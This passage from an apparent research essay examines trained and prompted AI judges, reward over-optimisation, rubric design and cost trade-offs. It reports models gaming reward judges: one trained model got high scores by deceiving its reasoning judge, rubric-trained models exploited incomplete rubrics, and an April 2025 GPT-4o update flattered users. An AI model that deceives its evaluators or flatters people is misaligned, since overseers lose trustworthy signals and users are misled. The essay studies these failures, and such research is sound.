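But the loop can only find faults that occur in the texts it compares. Suppose it compared the chisel note with notes a model had written in the "remarkable man" style. It would probably add a criterion against general praise. But if the model never wrote anything like the "six foot one" note, nothing would lead the optimiser to add a criterion against irrelevant details, and that note could still score well.

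Comparing human with machine text can also teach a judge to recognise who wrote a text instead of how good it is. In *BridgeAlign* (2026), a model trained to prefer human-written texts in the humanities and social sciences to machine-written ones picked up superficial signs of authorship, so the developers relabelled the pairs using a rubric written by experts. Human text isn't always better, either. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), expert writers marked signs of slop even in a news article that a person had written.

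Li and colleagues have some evidence that their rubrics detect more than human authorship. The human authors' lead over GPT-5.6 was 1.39 points for the best-written papers, 0.95 for middling ones and 0.37 for the weakest. A rubric that only detected human writing should have given the human authors a similar lead in all three groups. However, a model decided which papers were well written, so the pattern partly shows that two models agree.

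A rubric can favour the right text even when its criteria are weighted wrongly. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a model for writing rubrics that favour whichever of two replies people preferred. To help correct the weights, the method adds a second reward for ranking kinds of emotional support by how often the preferred reply uses them.

Learned rubrics also depend on the judge's interpretation. Meta's instructions describe a perfect score for selection as "surgically selective", but the judge has to decide what that means for a particular introduction. The small Qwen judge's failure on stories and Wikipedia suggests that a good description isn't enough if the model applying it can't recognise the quality described.

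The rubric also misses some features that are easy to measure. In the story test, the novelists averaged 17 words per sentence. The Qwen model averaged 13 before training and 27 after training on the learned rubrics. Li and colleagues then added a reward from a short program that compared 12 features, including average sentence length and the number of commas, with the human original. This brought the model's average down to 20 words, while its rubric score stayed at 8.2.

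## What happens when a model is trained against the judge

Training on Meta's learned rubrics raised the Qwen model's story score but also made its sentences much longer than the novelists'. A judge that ranks existing work well can miss changes like this once a developer trains another model against it. Over-optimisation is training against a judge past the point where a higher score means better work.

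### Choosing from more and more candidates

The simplest way to optimise against a judge is best-of-n selection, in which a model writes n outputs and the developer keeps the one the judge scores highest. Suppose a model writes three kinds of condolence note, and a judge scores them out of 10.

| Kind of note | Share of notes | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 5 | 5 |
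| Good | 9% | 8 | 8 |
| Contains an irrelevant detail, such as "six foot one" | 1% | 2 | 10 |

This judge would do well on a held-out set. It correctly ranks 89% of randomly drawn pairs of notes that differ in quality, because it's wrong only about a rare kind of note. But here is what happens, on average, to the note it selects.

| Notes to choose from | Judge's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
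| 1 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 6.4 |
| 20 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 9.3 | 4.2 |
| 500 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

With 10 or 20 notes, selection usually finds a good one. With 100, there is a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) that at least one note contains an irrelevant detail, and the judge will pick it. The score keeps rising, so you can't tell from the score alone when to stop. Reinforcement learning can fail in the same way, because it makes whatever scores highest more common.

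Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure this effect carefully. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones on its verdicts. When they optimised against the small judges, the large judge's score rose and then fell. For best-of-n selection, the change in the large judge's score followed a simple formula:

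gain = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far selection moves the outputs from what the model usually writes, and α and β depend on the small judge. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. For example, if quality peaks when the developer chooses from 10 outputs, choosing from about 740 returns quality to its starting level.

Random noise in the scores can't explain the fall in quality. If noise and quality are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, an output that scores 2 points above average is, on average, 1 point better than average. Such noise slows improvement but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those the judge learned from, where the features it relies on no longer indicate quality.

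Larger judges and more labels both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, judges of every size were barely better than chance. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point worked no better than stopping early.

### Renewing the judge with fresh expert feedback

If judges fail on unfamiliar outputs, one remedy is to collect new labels on the model's current outputs. Gao and colleagues didn't test this, but they predicted from their formula for reinforcement learning that dividing training into k rounds, each with a fresh judge, would raise the final true score in proportion to log k. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from two to four.

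Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested a version in which experts write critiques as well as giving scores:

1. Train a model against a cheap judge until the judge is over-optimised.
2. Stop, and have an expert critique and score some of the model's latest outputs.
3. Use this feedback to update the cheap judge, then continue training.

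Claude models stood in for human experts. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B learned to write 1,000-word stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan experiments in AI alignment research, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. In each experiment, the cheap judge was based on the same model that was being trained.

Ye and Benton first trained each model directly on the expert's scores, which raised the model's score by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans. They then measured how much of this gain they could get by training against each cheap judge instead. The counts below are approximate because the paper reports several only as ratios.

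| Source of the reward | Share of the gain, stories | Expert judgements, stories | Share of the gain, plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap judge with the expert's prompt | 8% | Only to decide when to stop | 39% |
| Cheap judge with revised rubrics in its prompt | up to 35% | 3,000 | 35% |
| Cheap judge fine-tuned on fewer critiques | 80% | 7,500 | 100% |
| Cheap judge fine-tuned on more critiques | 100% | 50,000 | 100% |
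| The expert | 100% | 150,000 | 100% |

In the prompted version, a strong model compared ten of the expert's gradings with the cheap judge's and wrote a rubric to bring the judge's gradings closer to the expert's. Ye and Benton generated 20 such rubrics for stories and used the three that produced scores closest to the expert's. After every 50 training steps, the expert scored about 100 outputs to check whether quality had fallen. Most of the 3,000 judgements were therefore used to choose rubrics and decide when to stop training, rather than to teach the judge.

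Nearly all the improvement came before the second revision of the rubric. For plans, revising the rubric worked no better than keeping the original prompt. Putting five of the expert's gradings in the prompt as examples worked worse than a rubric, because the model over-optimised against the judge sooner. Giving the judge separate examples for each story topic reached about 35%, with around 5,000 expert judgements, but the same method didn't help with plans.

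In the fine-tuned version, the cheap judge learned to write the expert's critique and score. Ye and Benton updated it at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps, without waiting for quality to fall. This version was clearly better, but it needed more labels. Fine-tuning on a small sample at first made the story judge agree less with the expert, and it needed thousands of critiques before it was useful. A developer with only a few hundred critiques would probably do better to revise the prompt.

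Feedback on newer stories seems to have been essential to the full gain. Ye and Benton restarted story training from the original model, using judges from different rounds. Training against the second- and third-round judges produced the full gain, but training against the first, which had learned only from the original model's stories, did not. At the start of training, all the judges agreed with the expert about equally well. The later judges did better only after several hundred steps, when the stories had changed.

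Training the judge on critiques also helped. A scalar judge trained on the same number of scores, but no critiques, was over-optimised within 200 steps in every round. A judge trained on critiques alone did as well as one trained on both critiques and scores.

This seems to conflict with the results for fiction, where learning to write explanations often made judges less accurate. One likely reason is that a Claude expert writes its critique first and bases its score on it, so much of what determines the score is already in words. The explanations in *LitBench* came from a model that hadn't cast the votes it was explaining. Human experts judging tacit quality may be closer to the second case, and their critiques might then help less. (For plans, the expert also reasoned privately before writing its critique, and the cheap judge did well without seeing that reasoning.)

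Human experts would also be slow: 7,500 critiques would take 1,250 hours at ten minutes each, the time the researchers in *TASTE* had for each proposal. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

### Judges that reason, and models that deceive them

In the same experiments, the expert that gave the feedback, Opus 4.1, also measured the result, so a story model that had learned to fool it would have looked like a success. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that this can happen in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*.

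Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the standard. It scored about 164,000 outputs on a scale from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate it. Some of the judges gave only a score, while others reasoned first. They then trained models against each judge and had gpt-oss-120b score the results. Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha on held-out outputs.

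| Judge | Agreement with the standard | Standard's scores for the models trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 0.88 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics | 0.90 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned from rewards alone | 0.86 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the standard | 0.86 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the standard | 0.89 | Kept rising |

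Models over-optimised against every score-only judge, although this took longer with larger judges. The rubrics that gpt-oss-120b had written for each request improved agreement but didn't prevent over-optimisation. The 4B reasoning judge agreed with the standard slightly less than the 14B score-only judge did, yet models trained against the 4B judge got much higher scores from the standard. Agreement on existing outputs was therefore a poor guide to what would happen in training.

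But when Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from one of the models trained against the 4B reasoning judge, they found that it got its high scores by consistently deceiving the judge instead of doing the task well. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions to warn it about the deception didn't help. The trained model, which has only 8 billion parameters, also beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1.

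The reasoning judges had presumably copied the standard closely enough to share its weaknesses, and GPT-4.1 shared some of them. Newer judges may be harder to fool, but a model trained against them will keep finding the weaknesses that remain. A second model's approval therefore isn't enough to show that training has worked, and a person has to read the outputs.

### Why accuracy on existing work can mislead

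Most of the judges in earlier sections, including *Scientific Judge* and *LitBench*, were tested for accuracy on existing outputs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during training, a reward model scores only new outputs from the model being trained, so its measured accuracy may not hold if these differ a lot from the test outputs.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that a judge's accuracy on its benchmark was a good predictor of performance in best-of-n selection. But in reinforcement learning, performance also depended on whether the judge and the model being trained came from the same model family.

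Accuracy also doesn't measure how finely a judge can separate similar outputs. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that answered true or false for each criterion in a rubric with judges that rated each criterion from 0 to 10. Training on the ratings produced the better model in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight where GPT-OSS-20B was the judge, but most of the differences between the trained models were small. GPT-OSS-20B's ratings nevertheless matched the verdicts of stronger models less often than its true-or-false answers did. Ratings probably helped because they produce fewer ties, and group-relative reinforcement learning gets no training signal from a group of outputs with identical scores.

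### Whether rubrics are harder to exploit

Rubrics should plausibly resist over-optimisation because they reward only what their authors listed, whereas a scalar judge can reward any feature that happened to go with good work in its training data. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence that good rubrics help.

They start from a standard result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model. In theory, the best the model can do is to follow this rule:

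new probability of an output ∝ old probability × e^(score / t)

The smaller t is, the further training can move the model. If t is 0.1, an output that scores 0.9 becomes about 55 times more likely relative to one that scores 0.5. Outputs with low scores almost disappear, so the judge's ability to tell excellent outputs from good ones matters far more than how it ranks the low-scoring ones. In the condolence example, the judge was wrong about only 1% of notes, but it gave those notes its highest scores.

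Zhang and colleagues therefore revised rubrics by comparing strong answers. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each question, compared the two answers that scored highest on it, and added or changed criteria to distinguish between them. The team repeated this with answers from 16 leading models, then used the rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base. The table shows the results for medical questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answer to one from Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of Qwen3-8B-Base.

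| Source of the reward | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| First rubrics | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Rubrics revised with one pair of strong answers | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Rubrics revised with four varied pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 |
| Scalar judge trained on the original model's answers | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Scalar judge trained on those and a stronger model's | 30.7% | 0.303 |

In longer training runs, models trained on the first rubrics, or on rubrics revised with a single pair, peaked early and then quickly got worse. Models trained on the best rubrics also got worse, but much later.

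The comparison with trained judges is less convincing. The scalar judges beat the first rubrics with only about 5,000 to 10,000 answers of each kind to learn from, and Zhang and colleagues note that others have trained such judges successfully on millions. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, labelled the scalar judges' data and chose the winners. The results also provide little evidence about tacit quality, because criteria are easy to write for most of the tasks. For one of their general datasets, Zhang and colleagues excluded creative writing and other requests without an objectively better answer, such as "Tell me a good bedtime story".

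Later work is less favourable to rubrics. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes training failures in which the judge misapplies the rubric from those in which the rubric leaves something out.

To measure the first, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions and had three frontier models check the judge's verdicts. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the three models unanimously rejected 39% of the medical criteria it had newly marked as met early in training, and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made much the same kinds of mistakes, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

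A stronger judge can't fix an incomplete rubric, however. After a model was trained on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the three frontier models preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a 7-point scale, they rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

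The rubrics' weighting may explain this. About 90% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted material was absent. It's much easier to list what a good answer should include than every way it could go wrong. Meta's first rubrics for academic prose had the same bias. HealthBench is also weighted towards content (76%), so the improvement in HealthBench scores in *Chasing the Tail* is weaker evidence of better answers than it looks.

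No people took part in that comparison, so the frontier models may give too little weight to completeness when they have no rubric. But the trained model's answers also contained more incorrect claims, which suggests at least part of the decline was real.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make a fixed rubric harder to exploit by ignoring a random 30% or 50% of its criteria at each training step, so that a shortcut that satisfies one criterion earns a reward only some of the time. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade its answers on separate benchmarks. On scientific questions, the score Sonnet gave fell 21.5 points from its peak when training used the full rubric, and still fell 16.4 points when training ignored half the criteria at each step.

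*RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method for repairing rubrics before training starts. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in a judge to study how models come to exploit them.

Together, these results suggest that a rubric can delay over-optimisation if it separates the best outputs and a strong model applies it. But the model being trained can still learn to exploit a fixed rubric, so developers have to keep checking its new outputs and correcting whatever the judge has missed, as they do with a trained judge.

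### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the rollout. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. People sometimes give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so a model trained on the ratings can learn to agree too much. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. It's not clear how much of the flattery came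 from the ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once and says each may have contributed.

The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, none of which measured flattery. A small group of users also tried the update and seemed to like it. But that test relied partly on the same kind of approval as the new reward, so it was unlikely to reveal that the model was winning approval by flattering users.

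Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none identified flattery as the problem. Problems often go unnamed like this when quality is hard to put into words. OpenAI put the positive test results ahead of the testers' impressions and released the update.

OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. It has since said it will add tests for flattery and block a release over concerns like the testers', even when the measurements look good.

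## How well trained judges handle new topics, new fields and newer models

When a developer trains a model against a judge, the model's outputs drift away from those the judge was trained on. A judge can also be given unfamiliar work because its use has changed. Suppose a developer trained a judge on condolence notes about parents. People might start asking for notes about colleagues, a new topic in the same field. The developer might use the judge in a new field, such as obituaries, or for readers with a different standard, such as a family that dislikes anecdotes. Or a newer model might write the notes, with faults other than the "remarkable man" style.

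The old labels are still correct for new questions and newer models, though they may not cover enough cases. If the standard changes, some of them become wrong, and collecting more labels under the old standard won't help.

### New questions and newer models

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured the effects of new questions and newer models separately. They had nine language models answer olympiad-style maths problems. Four weaker models solved 17% to 26% of them, and five stronger models solved 42% to 50%. The stronger models were mostly newer, so their answers stood in for those of future models. Judges chose between a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so they couldn't do well by recognising a model's style. A judge counted as right only if it picked the right answer both when it came first and when it came second.

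Singh and colleagues trained three judges with 8 to 24 billion parameters to imitate good evaluations, with direct preference optimisation, or with both methods. In the tables below, an "old judge" learned from the weaker models' answers and a "new judge" from the stronger models'. They repeated the tests with two of the judges on multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects. The ranges are in percentage points and cover all the judges and training methods.

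| Measure | How to calculate it | Maths | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future-proofing | Old judge's accuracy on newer answers, minus its accuracy on older ones | −6.2 to −0.9 | −1.8 to −0.1 |
| Refresh advantage | New judge's accuracy on newer answers, minus the old judge's | +0.3 to +7.6 | +1.3 to +4.4 |
| Backward compatibility | New judge's accuracy on older answers, minus the old judge's | −3.3 to +2.1 | −0.2 to +1.4 |
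| Question generalisation | A judge's accuracy on new questions, minus its accuracy on new answers to its training questions | −10.2 to +0.6 | −4.5 to −1.2 |

The next table gives percentage accuracy on new maths questions for the judges trained with direct preference optimisation. Each cell shows accuracy on older answers, then on newer ones.

| Training | Llama 8B | Ministral 8B | Mistral 24B |
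|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8, 27.8 | 33.8, 29.1 | 40.8, 38.0 |
| Older answers | 39.4, 33.9 | 56.4, 54.9 | 68.6, 65.4 |
| Newer answers | 39.6, 40.9 | 57.2, 59.2 | 66.3, 69.7 |
| Older answers, then newer | 40.1, 37.2 | 55.3, 54.8 | 66.8, 66.1 |

Every old judge was less accurate on newer answers than on older ones, but the untrained models also lost about 3 to 5 points, so the drop alone doesn't show that the judges had gone out of date. The refresh advantage is better evidence because it compares old and new judges on the same answers. It was positive in every case and averaged about 4 points on maths.

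On newer answers, the old judges in the table still beat the untrained models by 6, 26 and 27 points. Part of that gain probably came from learning not to choose an answer by its position, which is just as useful when the answers come from a newer model. The new judges also did nearly as well as the old ones on older answers, so a developer who replaces a judge doesn't usually need to keep the old one.

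Singh and colleagues also tried updating the old judges with one pass through the newer answers, instead of retraining them from scratch. On newer answers, the update added 3.3 points of accuracy for Llama, nothing for Ministral and 0.7 for Mistral, while full retraining added 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4. These figures don't support their conclusion that the update almost removes the advantage of full retraining for two of the three judges.

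The update narrowed the gap between older and newer answers for all three judges, but for Ministral and Mistral this was mainly because they got worse on older answers. The update used about a third as many training steps as full retraining and penalised changes to the judge more strongly, which may be why it achieved so little. With a weaker penalty, Llama gained slightly more, but the other two became less accurate on newer answers than before the update.

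New questions reduced accuracy slightly more than newer models did. On average, the maths judges were about 5 points less accurate on new questions than on new answers to questions from their training data, and the largest judge's accuracy fell the most. The untrained models' scores on the two sets differed by less than 2 points, so the new questions weren't much harder. The trained judges had probably memorised something about the training questions, such as their solutions. This is another reason to split data by question.

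All these questions have a right answer, so the results may not apply to quality that cannot be fully put into words. Scientific Judge did about as well on papers published after its training data ended, but that tests newer research rather than the output of newer models.

### A new field

Machine translation researchers, who call judges "metrics", have been training them for longer than researchers in most other fields. Each year the WMT conference has people rate translations, and developers train judges for the next comparison on the ratings from earlier years. The texts often come from the same fields every year, such as news, so a judge could do well at WMT without being much use elsewhere.

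Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested trained metrics on biomedical research abstracts in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*. Linguists with medical experience marked the errors in about 25,000 translated segments across 11 language pairs.

A judge's raw scores in two fields aren't comparable, because one set of translations may simply be harder to rank. Zouhar and colleagues therefore measured how far each judge beat simple formulas that compare the wording of a translation with a human one. Trained judges such as COMET beat the formulas by a wide margin on WMT's texts. On the biomedical texts their lead was much smaller, and in some cases they did worse than the formulas. Judges that used language models but hadn't learned from human ratings didn't lose their lead in this way. (The comparison assumes that the formulas work equally well in both fields,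 which may not be true.)

However, COMET was still the best judge on the biomedical texts, and it improved quickly when trained on biomedical ratings. Its correlation with human rankings (Kendall's tau, where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.287 to 0.313 with 1,000 ratings and to 0.328 with 6,000. Training its underlying language model on more biomedical text, without ratings, didn't help, so the problem seems to have been what COMET had learned from its original ratings rather than a lack of medical vocabulary.

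Prompted judges also lost much of their lead over the formulas. Zouhar and colleagues couldn't say why, because the companies behind the models hadn't disclosed what was in the training data. So prompting a general model doesn't guarantee good results in a new field either.

In this experiment the field changed, but the way of marking errors stayed nearly the same. A change in the standard of quality can reduce a judge's accuracy more than a change of field. For example, the fiction judge trained on professional writers' edits did no better than guessing when tested on crowd votes. Training it on more professional edits would probably not have fixed that.

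### Trained and prompted judges at WMT

Trained judges were the best at WMT for several years, through 2024. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that large prompted models were best at ranking whole translation systems, where scoring errors on single segments tend to average out. But the best at scoring single segments were three older measures that compare a translation with a reference translation and were not trained on human ratings. One of them, chrF, only counts short sequences of characters that the two translations share.

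Lavie and colleagues call this surprising and say it needs more analysis. They had deliberately chosen texts that were hard to translate, with longer segments and a wider variety of languages, so the texts were less like what the trained judges had learned from than usual. Old technology can't fully explain the result, because one of the trained judges was built by fine-tuning Gemma 3, a recent open-weight model (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025, *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*).

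By 2026, prompted judges were well ahead on both measures. *Hy-MT3* (2026), which describes a family of translation models from Tencent, reproduces some of that year's official results. The first column of scores in the table is the correlation between the judge's score differences and the raters' for pairs of translations. The second shows how well the judge identified the better of two translation systems.

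| Judge | Kind | Single segments | Whole systems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Prompted | 0.736 | 0.924 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Prompted | 0.735 | 0.920 | 0.828 |
| chrF | Formula | 0.601 | 0.890 | 0.746 |
| COMET-22 | Trained | 0.610 | 0.862 | 0.736 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Prompted | 0.510 | 0.884 | 0.697 |
| xCOMET XXL | Trained | 0.540 | 0.822 | 0.681 |

The two trained judges in the table date from 2022 and 2023, and COMET-22 learned mostly from WMT data from 2017 to 2019. The table shows that recent general models outperform old trained judges, but it doesn't show how a newly trained judge would have done.

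The trained judges also faced several changes at once. WMT (2026) introduced a new scoring method in which raters see three translations side by side. The segments were several sentences long, whereas data from 2024 and earlier used single sentences. Some language pairs had no earlier ratings to learn from.

Prompted judges also do worse when they use an old model. Llama 3.3 70B, released in December 2024, scored lower than COMET-22 and chrF. The prompts may have differed, but the gap of 0.133 between Llama and Gemini is large enough that the model probably explains most of it. Detailed criteria made much less difference. Tencent's own judge, which used a translation rubric with Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored 0.832, compared with 0.830 for the official Gemini entry.

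Cohere found the same advantage for prompted judges on other data. *North Small Translate* (2026) compared judges with human ratings of 24,000 translated segments in 10 languages and reports that prompted judges did significantly better than xCOMET.

A prompted judge can also depend on old labels. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, describe a WMT entry that prompts GPT-5.4 for a score without asking it to list errors or give reasons. They used human ratings from 2023 and 2025 to choose the model and the prompt. One task was to pick out translations without errors, which requires a cut-off score, and they couldn't know whether a cut-off that suited the old ratings would suit the new scoring method. They therefore looked for a judge whose accuracy changed little when the cut-off moved, even if another judge was more accurate at its best cut-off. If the cut-off still turns out to be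 wrong, changing that one number is much easier than retraining a judge.

Translation probably suits prompted judges better than fiction does, because much of its quality can be put into words. Raters mark errors such as omissions and mistranslations, and a model that knows both languages better should find more of them. But professionals can disagree about which translation is better. In a test for *Hy-MT3*, ten professional annotators matched an expert standard on 54.7% of pairs on average, and a prompted judge with a rubric matched it on 59.9%.

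### Whether a trained judge can replace a general one

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, concluded that a fine-tuned judge is not a general substitute for GPT-4. The open-weight judges they tested could match or beat GPT-4 on test sets that resembled the judges' training data, but did worse on other kinds of judging. They argued that such a judge is in effect a classifier for one task.

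Later judges, trained on broader data, did better, and SFR-Judge beat GPT-4o on average. Feng and colleagues found that fine-tuning made most of the six judges they tested more consistent, though a judge can be consistently wrong.

The later evidence still supports a weaker version of the claim. RubriX lost its lead on most labels from unfamiliar sources, and reward models trained on other kinds of preference were poor judges of creative writing. So a broadly trained judge can be useful for many tasks, but it can't learn a standard that is missing from its labels.

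### Whether general models soon overtake trained judges

A trained judge stays the same while general models improve every few months. Collecting labels and training it may seem a waste of effort if a better general model will soon overtake it. The translation results are good evidence for this, and so are the large gains on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively right.

Progress has been much slower on other tasks. Newer models hardly improved on MT-Bench, where the labels record experts' preferences. GPT-5.2 was still close to chance on creative texts, and so were Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on AI safety proposals. Newer models made only small gains for their price on Bridgewater's financial tasks.

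The gains seem largest where a judge can find a mistake by knowing more or reasoning for longer, and smallest where the labels record a preference that nobody has fully explained. This pattern is only rough, because noisy labels limit how much any judge can improve on MT-Bench and few of these tests cover the same task across many generations of models. Still, it suggests that the argument from general progress is weakest for tacit quality.

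Judging may also get harder as models improve, because good answers are often closer in quality. Feng and colleagues found that judges were about three times as inconsistent when all the answers came from one model as when they came from models of very different ability. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of the harder cases. People found these comparisons harder too, taking 10.4 minutes for each instead of 7.3. Judges may therefore have to improve just to stay as reliable on newer outputs.

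The argument also assumes that nobody updates the trained judge, but a developer can reuse the labels to train a newer model. Juraska and colleagues did this when they built the latest version of their translation judge on Gemma 3. The updated judge benefits from general progress in models as well as from the labels, provided the standard hasn't changed. Singh and colleagues' results suggest that the developer should also add labelled outputs from current models.

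Rebuilding a judge doesn't guarantee that it will beat a prompted one. The judge built on Gemma 3 didn't come first at WMT in 2025, but it has only 12 billion parameters, and the best prompted models were probably much larger.

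## What each kind of judge costs and how far it can be inspected

A developer who rebuilds a trained judge on a newer model can keep the old labels, but still has to pay for new labels, training and tests. A prompted judge is cheap to set up but usually costs more to run. Which is cheaper overall depends mostly on how many judgements the developer needs.

### When a trained judge pays for itself

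Training is often the smallest cost. Paramasivam and Rajkumar trained RubriX in 2.8 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip, for about $10, assuming a rental price of $3.50 an hour. But that covers only the final run. Su and colleagues needed several rounds of experiments before their financial judge beat prompting.

Labels usually cost much more, and their price depends on their source. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports spending about $4,000 on 100,000 labels from GPT-4, or 4 cents each. An expert who earns $120 an hour and takes 90 seconds to compare two condolence notes costs $3 per label, or 75 times as much. GPT-4's labels would be a poor substitute for the expert's, because a judge trained on them learns to reproduce GPT-4's preferences.

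Testing and renewal add to the fixed cost. In return, each judgement is cheaper, so the trained judge pays for itself after a certain number of judgements:

break-even volume = fixed cost / (price of a prompted judgement − price of a trained one)

In an invented example, a developer buys 5,000 expert labels at $3 each, keeps 1,000 of them for testing, and spends another $1,000 on training runs, for a total of $16,000. A prompted judgement costs $0.02. If the trained judge is 13.8 times cheaper, as in Su and colleagues' comparison, each of its judgements costs about $0.00145, a saving of $0.01855. The developer breaks even after 16,000 / 0.01855, or about 862,500, judgements.

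A magazine that receives 50 stories a day would take 47 years to reach that number. But training a model against a judge uses judgements much faster. Ye and Benton needed about 150,000 to train their story model directly on the expert's scores, so a developer would break even after six runs of that size.

The table shows how the answer changes if one assumption changes.

| Change to the example | Break-even volume |
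|---|---|
| None | 862,500 |
| The trained judge costs nothing to run | 800,000 |
| The price of a prompted judgement falls to $0.01 | 1,871,000 |
| The developer renews the trained judge once, for $8,000 | 1,293,750 |
| The developer would have bought the 1,000 test labels anyway | 700,800 |

Making the trained judge cheaper to run hardly helps, because it already costs so little. The price of the prompted judge matters much more. Renewal also matters, because if the trained judge needs an $8,000 renewal every six months, it has to make 431,250 judgements in that time to cover it.

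The formula assumes that both judges are equally accurate. Su and colleagues' trained model made 6.5 fewer mistakes per 100 documents than the best prompted one. If each mistake costs the user $1, the trained model saves another $0.065 per judgement, and the break-even volume falls to about 191,500. At the same cost per mistake, a trained judge that made two more mistakes per 100 than the prompted one would never pay for itself.

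The saving also depends on what the developer compares the trained judge with. Paramasivam and Rajkumar timed RubriX against a prompted version of Qwen3-8B, the model they had built it from. The prompted model took 32 milliseconds per judgement with five rubric levels of 10 tokens each and 516 with five levels of 3,000 tokens each, compared with RubriX's steady 28. So a small prompted model is nearly as fast as a small trained one if the rubric is short. (RubriX took 423 milliseconds the first time it met the long rubric. They had also turned off a feature that lets a prompted model reuse repeated text, which might have narrowed the gap.)

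### How many labels a judge can save

A prompted judge needs human labels too, because without them nobody knows how often it is wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that a judge's raw verdicts usually give a biased estimate of a model's quality, and that estimating and correcting the bias takes human labels. The correction may differ between models, so labels for an old model's outputs may not be enough to test a new one.

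Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, worked out how far a judge can reduce the number of labels. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a new model's condolence notes an expert would accept. The expert marks a small random sample, and the judge marks those notes and many others. If 1 means accept and 0 means reject, the estimate is:

estimated share = judge's average mark on the other notes + average of (expert's mark − judge's mark) on the sample

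The second term removes the judge's bias. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no marks, no unbiased method can do better than a weighted version of this estimate. However many notes the judge marks, it saves at most a fraction ρ² of the expert labels, where ρ is the correlation between its marks and the expert's.

Their main result is that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge agrees with the expert at least half the time, but no more often than the expert accepts the model's work. The judge can then save at most half of the expert labels, and often far fewer. Suppose the expert would accept 80% of the notes, and the judge is right 80% of the time about both good and bad notes. Then ρ² is 0.26, so the developer still needs 735 expert labels to get the precision that 1,000 would give without the judge.

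A judge can agree with the expert often and still save no labels. For example, if 80% of the notes are good, a judge that accepts every note agrees with the expert 80% of the time.

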